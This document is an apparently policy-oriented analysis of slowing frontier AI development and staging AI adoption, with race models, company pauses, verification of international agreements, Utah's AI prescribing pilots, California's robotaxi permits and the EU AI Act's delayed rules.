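The case for slowing down depends on what companies do with the extra time. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can be harmful. In the example, requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies spend longer running dangerous models. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

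### Why a race makes companies less careful

Rivals respond to each other, but Gan's model treats the rival as a fixed deadline. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this interaction as a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that no disaster follows if that team wins. More safety makes a team slower, and the team with the highest capability minus s wins.

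Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. A safe win is worth 1 to the team that wins and 1 − e to the other, where e measures how much each team dislikes the other's victory. The follower therefore overtakes if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, or s > Δ/e

So the leader can afford a safety level of at most Δ/e.

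| Lead (Δ) | Dislike of the other team's victory (e) | Highest safety level the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Armstrong and his co-authors found that halving the hostility between teams makes the race as much safer as doubling the lead does. They also found that adding teams can make the race more dangerous. Better information about rivals' capabilities can do the same, which suggests that evaluators inside a company should confirm that it follows the rules without telling competitors how far ahead it is. Gan lists two race models from 2026 in which rivals also make strategic choices, one by Fudenberg and Koh and one by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors.

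### When one company slows down alone

OpenAI says that after the Hugging Face break-in it deactivated the more capable of the two models involved, an internal research prototype it never meant to release, and restricted researchers' access to it.

OpenAI has also promised that if the danger reaches the highest level in its safety policies, it will pause development until it can build better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the break-in might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by late July. Such a promise is weak when the company itself decides whether it has to stop, because it would lose by stopping.

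Anthropic has slowed development even though no incident forced it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. During the delay, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The article describes this gap as a sign of competitive and investor pressure.

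Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months. With a 14-day wait, each model can help with research for about 106 of the 120 days before the next one arrives, compared with only 30 days under a 90-day wait. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, researchers would always have to use a model at least two generations old. Anthropic's 14-day wait therefore gives evaluators some time with each model but probably does little to slow research.

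A company also has too little reason to slow down alone, because it bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. If three companies each cause a 1 percent risk per month and one halves its own, the total falls only from about 3 percent to 2.5 percent. If the slower company loses customers to the other two and they speed up as a result, the total may not fall at all. Nolan reports that experts see this as the reason the companies want a neutral body to hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

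### How long does a national lead last?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American ones. They use American discoveries and train their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation.

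If the lead is six months, the estimate implies that Chinese companies would advance at half their usual pace with nothing new to copy. In the simplest case, this gives the United States the same total delay whether it halts or merely slows down. If it halts, China closes the gap in 12 months. If it continues at half speed, Chinese companies have some new work to copy and advance at three-quarters of their usual pace. The gap then lasts 24 months, in which the United States loses 12 months of progress. In general,

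total delay available = lead / share of its usual pace that the rival keeps without copying

If copying made no difference, the United States could delay by only six months, and learn-then-replay would need safety research to be 0.91 times as productive as Gan assumes. The claim that slowing at home also slows imitators therefore matters a great deal, but it rests on a rough estimate. The claim could also become less true, because Chinese companies would need to copy less once their own AI systems could do much of the research.

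Poor security makes a lead in AI less valuable at any pace of development. If a rival can steal a model soon after an American company builds it, racing ahead helps the rival too. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could end up with a larger lead if it slowed down while its companies improved their security.

Strict rules may also push research abroad. Suppose a rule removes 100 units of risky research from one country, but 30 of them move to another country where weaker rules make each unit twice as dangerous. Those 30 units are then as dangerous as 60 were at home, so the rule reduces the danger by only 40 units. If half of the research moved, the total danger would not fall at all. A government can limit this by applying its rule to all of a company's computing power, wherever it is located, but that would not stop foreign companies from hiring the company's researchers.

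### Checking that others have slowed down

Within one country, evaluators with the same access as employees could check most of the proposed rules. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Evaluators can fairly easily see how much computing power a company has and whether it is training models or serving customers. Telling safety research from other research is much harder, so the AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their safety research.

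Checking another country is even harder than checking a company, because a government has more ways to hide its work. The AI Futures Project suggests monitoring the connections between chips in data centres, or modifying data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Neither would reveal data centres that inspectors do not know about. Without preparation, an international pause might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. But an agreement could last for years or even decades, whereas the United States can probably slow down alone for only about a year.

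An agreement to slow development could leave countries with a lot of unused computing power, and if it collapsed, AI progress might be very fast. In Gan's model, however, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because companies have more computing power afterwards and spend less time at each dangerous level. This assumes that rushing doesn't make the move to a stronger model more dangerous. If rushing adds a lot of danger, the same pause could raise the risk.

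## What has happened where governments staged the use of AI?

Utah has come closest to the staged adoption that the economic models support. It lets AI prescribe some low-risk drugs under close supervision, and relaxes the supervision only if doctors agree with the software's decisions. California permits driverless cars in stages and has withdrawn some permissions. The European Union has postponed many of its rules while companies continue to use AI. None of these cases yet shows how much harm staging prevents.

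### Utah's prescribing pilots

In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency responsible for the rule consents. The office may extend an agreement twice and end it at any time. It says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is less willing to test a use of AI if a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model also lets in the least dangerous uses first.

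The first prescribing pilot began in January 2026. Software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, and a second company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions. Nolla Health's pilot, which began in the autumn, goes further because its software diagnoses acne and starts treatment. The software can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, and it must turn away children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

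| Company | First stage | Condition for moving on | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | A physician approves every renewal | 250 renewals in each group of drugs, and the state's approval | Physicians check renewals afterwards, then only a random sample |
| Legion Health | A clinician approves the first 250 requests | More than 98% agreement | Clinicians check the next 1,000 afterwards, with a 99% target, then only samples |
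| Nolla Health | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | At least 95% agreement, and no patient treated whom the software should have turned away | Physicians check decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, then a weekly sample |

Legion's figures come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Accounts of Nolla's pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes approval by one physician in the first stage, while the state's FAQ requires approval by two and an agreement rate that holds across hundreds of cases.

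In all three pilots, a company that misses its target stays in its current stage. Advancement therefore depends on evidence, whereas the sandbox in Acemoglu and Lensman's model opens on a date fixed in advance. The requirement seems to have had some effect, since Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

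### What can 100 or 500 cases reveal?

A hundred cases are enough to show that a system is bad, but too few to reliably reveal a rare danger. The table assumes that the reviewing physicians recognise every serious error.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing at least one in 100 cases | Chance of seeing at least one in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
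| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

By the rule of three, 100 cases without a serious error rule out only error rates above about 3 percent, and 500 rule out rates above about 0.6 percent. That may be enough for acne creams, where most mistakes would mean irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, but it would not be enough for blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, points out that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

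Doctronic's original agreement let it move to the next stage after 250 renewals in total, little more than one per drug. If blood thinners made up 2 percent of renewals, physicians would have checked about five blood thinner renewals by then. Utah has since changed the rule to require 250 renewals for each group of drugs. A group with 2 percent of renewals would reach that target after about 12,500 renewals overall, so groups of rarely used drugs will take much longer to reach it than groups of common ones. The change brings Utah's staging closer to the sector-by-sector adoption in the models.

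The agreement targets are also less strict than they look when the number of cases is small. A system that physicians would agree with 93 percent of the time in the long run has a 29 percent chance of reaching 95 percent over 100 cases by luck, and about a 5 percent chance over 500 cases. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its software's recommendations. A system with a true agreement rate of exactly 96 percent would fail a 95 percent test over 100 cases about one time in five.

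Once physicians check only samples, they can still notice if the software gets worse overall. If a faulty update raised the error rate from 1 to 5 percent, an audit of 100 prescriptions would find about five errors instead of one. But a 10 percent sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including any particular dangerous prescription. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review becomes occasional under this design. The objection is fair for rare errors, though a physician who approved thousands of routine renewals in a row might also miss some of those errors.

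### Agreement with whom?

Doctronic's agreement rate in its first five months depends on how agreement is counted. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. A second physician approved most of the renewals that the first did not agree with, so counting approval by either physician raises the rate to 97 percent. The software would therefore pass Nolla's 95 percent test only if either physician's approval counted, and it would fail Legion's 98 percent test on both counts.

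The software referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a human. Physicians thought 69 percent of these referrals were right and the rest overly cautious. If we count the overly cautious ones as disagreements, the first physician agreed with the software in about 85 percent of all cases. But a needless referral does much less harm than a wrong approval, so a single rate that combines the two is a poor measure of safety. The state would do better to set a separate limit for wrong approvals.

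The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might well help patients, but the cases already reviewed would be weaker evidence about the altered software, because it would be partly a new product. Waymo's past miles also become weaker evidence whenever the company updates its software.

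Some harms would not show up in agreement rates. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on their other health problems. Every renewal can be correct while the patient goes years without a blood pressure reading. The American College of Physicians likewise argues that a refill request can be a chance to catch a worsening condition. Utah limits the number of refills before a patient must see a clinician, which should reduce this harm, but a pilot of one or two years may be too short to measure it.

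Evidence on benefits is just as limited. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, because most benefits were to be measured in later stages. Doctronic says that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30 percent of the problem. If that is right, even a small improvement would be valuable, so Utah should be measuring benefits from the start.

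### Could Utah turn back?

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned of only after the state signed the agreement. The state refused the next day, arguing that a physician was still approving every renewal and so the pilot already met the normal standard of care (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

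That was a reasonable answer to the request for immediate suspension, since the unsupervised renewals that worried the board had not begun, but a weaker one to the complaint that nobody had consulted the board beforehand. The two sides have since set up a working group, and the state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

The pilots would be easy to reverse for now. A company must report a severe injury to a patient within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. Patients can return to an ordinary doctor, since the pilots are small and no clinic has closed because of them. In terms of the two-period example, nearly every adopter can switch back. This would change if doctors came to rely on the software and each took on thousands more patients, as Oskowitz hopes they will.

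Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects to Utah's whole approach. He thinks regulators should test medical AI against common national standards before patients use it, much as they license doctors. He argues that companies in Utah set their own benchmarks and promise to study performance later. The state replies that companies may only propose benchmarks, which regulators must approve. But the state had little evidence on renewals when it let Doctronic start, which supports Bressman's case for testing first. The first stage is a fairly safe way to get that evidence because a physician approves every prescription, so his objection is stronger against the later stages.

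Utah has also adopted one of the theoretical remedies by requiring companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. However, the state can waive only its own rules, and federal law may require the Food and Drug Administration to review such software first. The agency has not intervened in the pilots so far, but it still could.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and general use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. A robotaxi company therefore goes through several stages of approval before it can charge for driverless rides.

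For most of the programme's history, companies reported their miles and collisions, and officials used their judgement without requiring a particular crash rate at any step. In 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. American roads see about one reported injury for every 1.3 million miles driven, so officials could spot clumsy driving in 50,000 miles but would learn almost nothing about injuries.

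California has tightened its restrictions on driverless cars more than once. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet. In October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

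The latest reversal was narrower. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to serve city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo says nobody was hurt, so the state acted on a warning sign before any injuries had occurred. Waiting for a statistically clear rise in injuries might have taken years. The state also withdrew only the use in which the problem had appeared.

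Both reversals were possible because a few companies own all the robotaxis and can take them off the road within hours, and because passengers could still call a taxi with a driver. If robotaxis put most human drivers out of business, a suspension would leave many people without a ride, and regulators would probably be slower to order it.

### Europe delays the rules and lets use continue

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk and applies its rules to them on different dates. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

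| Rule | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people | None | December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

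Except for its bans, the AI Act delays regulation while letting adoption continue, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox the dangerous sectors wait to adopt AI. Under the Act, a company may use AI to screen job applicants today, subject to older laws on privacy and discrimination, but the duties meant to make that use safer come later.

The Act may encourage companies to adopt early. High-risk systems on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can avoid duties that a competitor launching two months later must meet. The 16-month delay gives more systems time to qualify for this exemption.

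When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it wanted the duties to start once the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were ready, with a final deadline in case they were late. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which weren't based on evidence about harm. Waiting for standards makes sense because companies can't easily follow rules that nobody has spelled out. But regulators will learn about harms during the wait only if somebody studies the systems.

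The Act also requires every member state to provide a sandbox, where companies can develop and test AI under supervision. Companies that follow the supervisor's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but they remain liable for damage to others. Spain started early with a pilot for twelve high-risk systems. Its main published result has been a set of guides to complying with the Act, which are useful to small companies but don't show whether the sandbox prevented any harm.

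### What financial sandboxes have shown

Financial regulators have the longest experience with sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 to let firms test new products on a limited number of real customers. It accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two rounds, and 41 of the 50 ran a test.

The regulator turned away about two-thirds of applicants, so the accepted firms may have been better to begin with. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, reduce this problem by comparing firms already in the sandbox with firms that entered later. They find that firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. However, firms still choose when to apply, and some may do so when they are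 ready to look for investors.

These results measure how sandboxes affect firms, and we know much less about how they affect customers. Even if none of the 41 tests had seriously hurt anyone, the true rate of harmful products could have been as high as 7 percent. When a regulator persuades a firm to drop a bad product, there is also no record of the losses that customers avoided. More investment is a benefit if the products are good, but it could equally mean that the regulator's approval made bad products look credible.

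### How lobbying changes the path

In the models, a planner moves forward or back based on the evidence. Real regulators also hear from people who stand to gain or lose from the decision. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. The EU later approved a shorter delay for the high-risk rules. It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, because the standards were also late, which was an independent reason for the delay.

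In the United States, both sides are lobbying over medical AI. Perrone reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. The institute's director for health policy attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income. Doctors' financial interest has no bearing on whether Smith is right about blood thinners, which the pilot's data could help to settle.

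A pilot can also create a new interest group. Doctronic's other chief executive, Matt Pavelle, says that repeat use of its service is "off the charts". If the state later wanted to end the pilot, it would face a company with investors, as well as patients used to quick renewals. This might make the technology politically hard to withdraw, even if users could easily give it up.

The rule from the two-period example can show when this matters. Suppose every adopter could switch back, but lobbying might stop the government from acting on bad news. The chance of that happening replaces *s*, the share of adopters who are stuck. With a benefit of 10 and a 30 percent chance of a harm of 50, adopting now is still better unless the chance that lobbying would succeed exceeds 83 percent. If the harm were 200, the limit would be about 18 percent. Political pressure is therefore a serious objection to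 a trial in which mistakes could kill many people, but only a minor objection to a trial of acne creams.

Automatic rules can weaken the pressure. Utah's agreements expire unless the state renews them, and a severe injury brings back full review without a new political decision. But these rules apply only in Utah. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. If other states license AI prescribing before Utah's later stages produce results, most patients will get the technology without the evidence the pilots were meant to provide.
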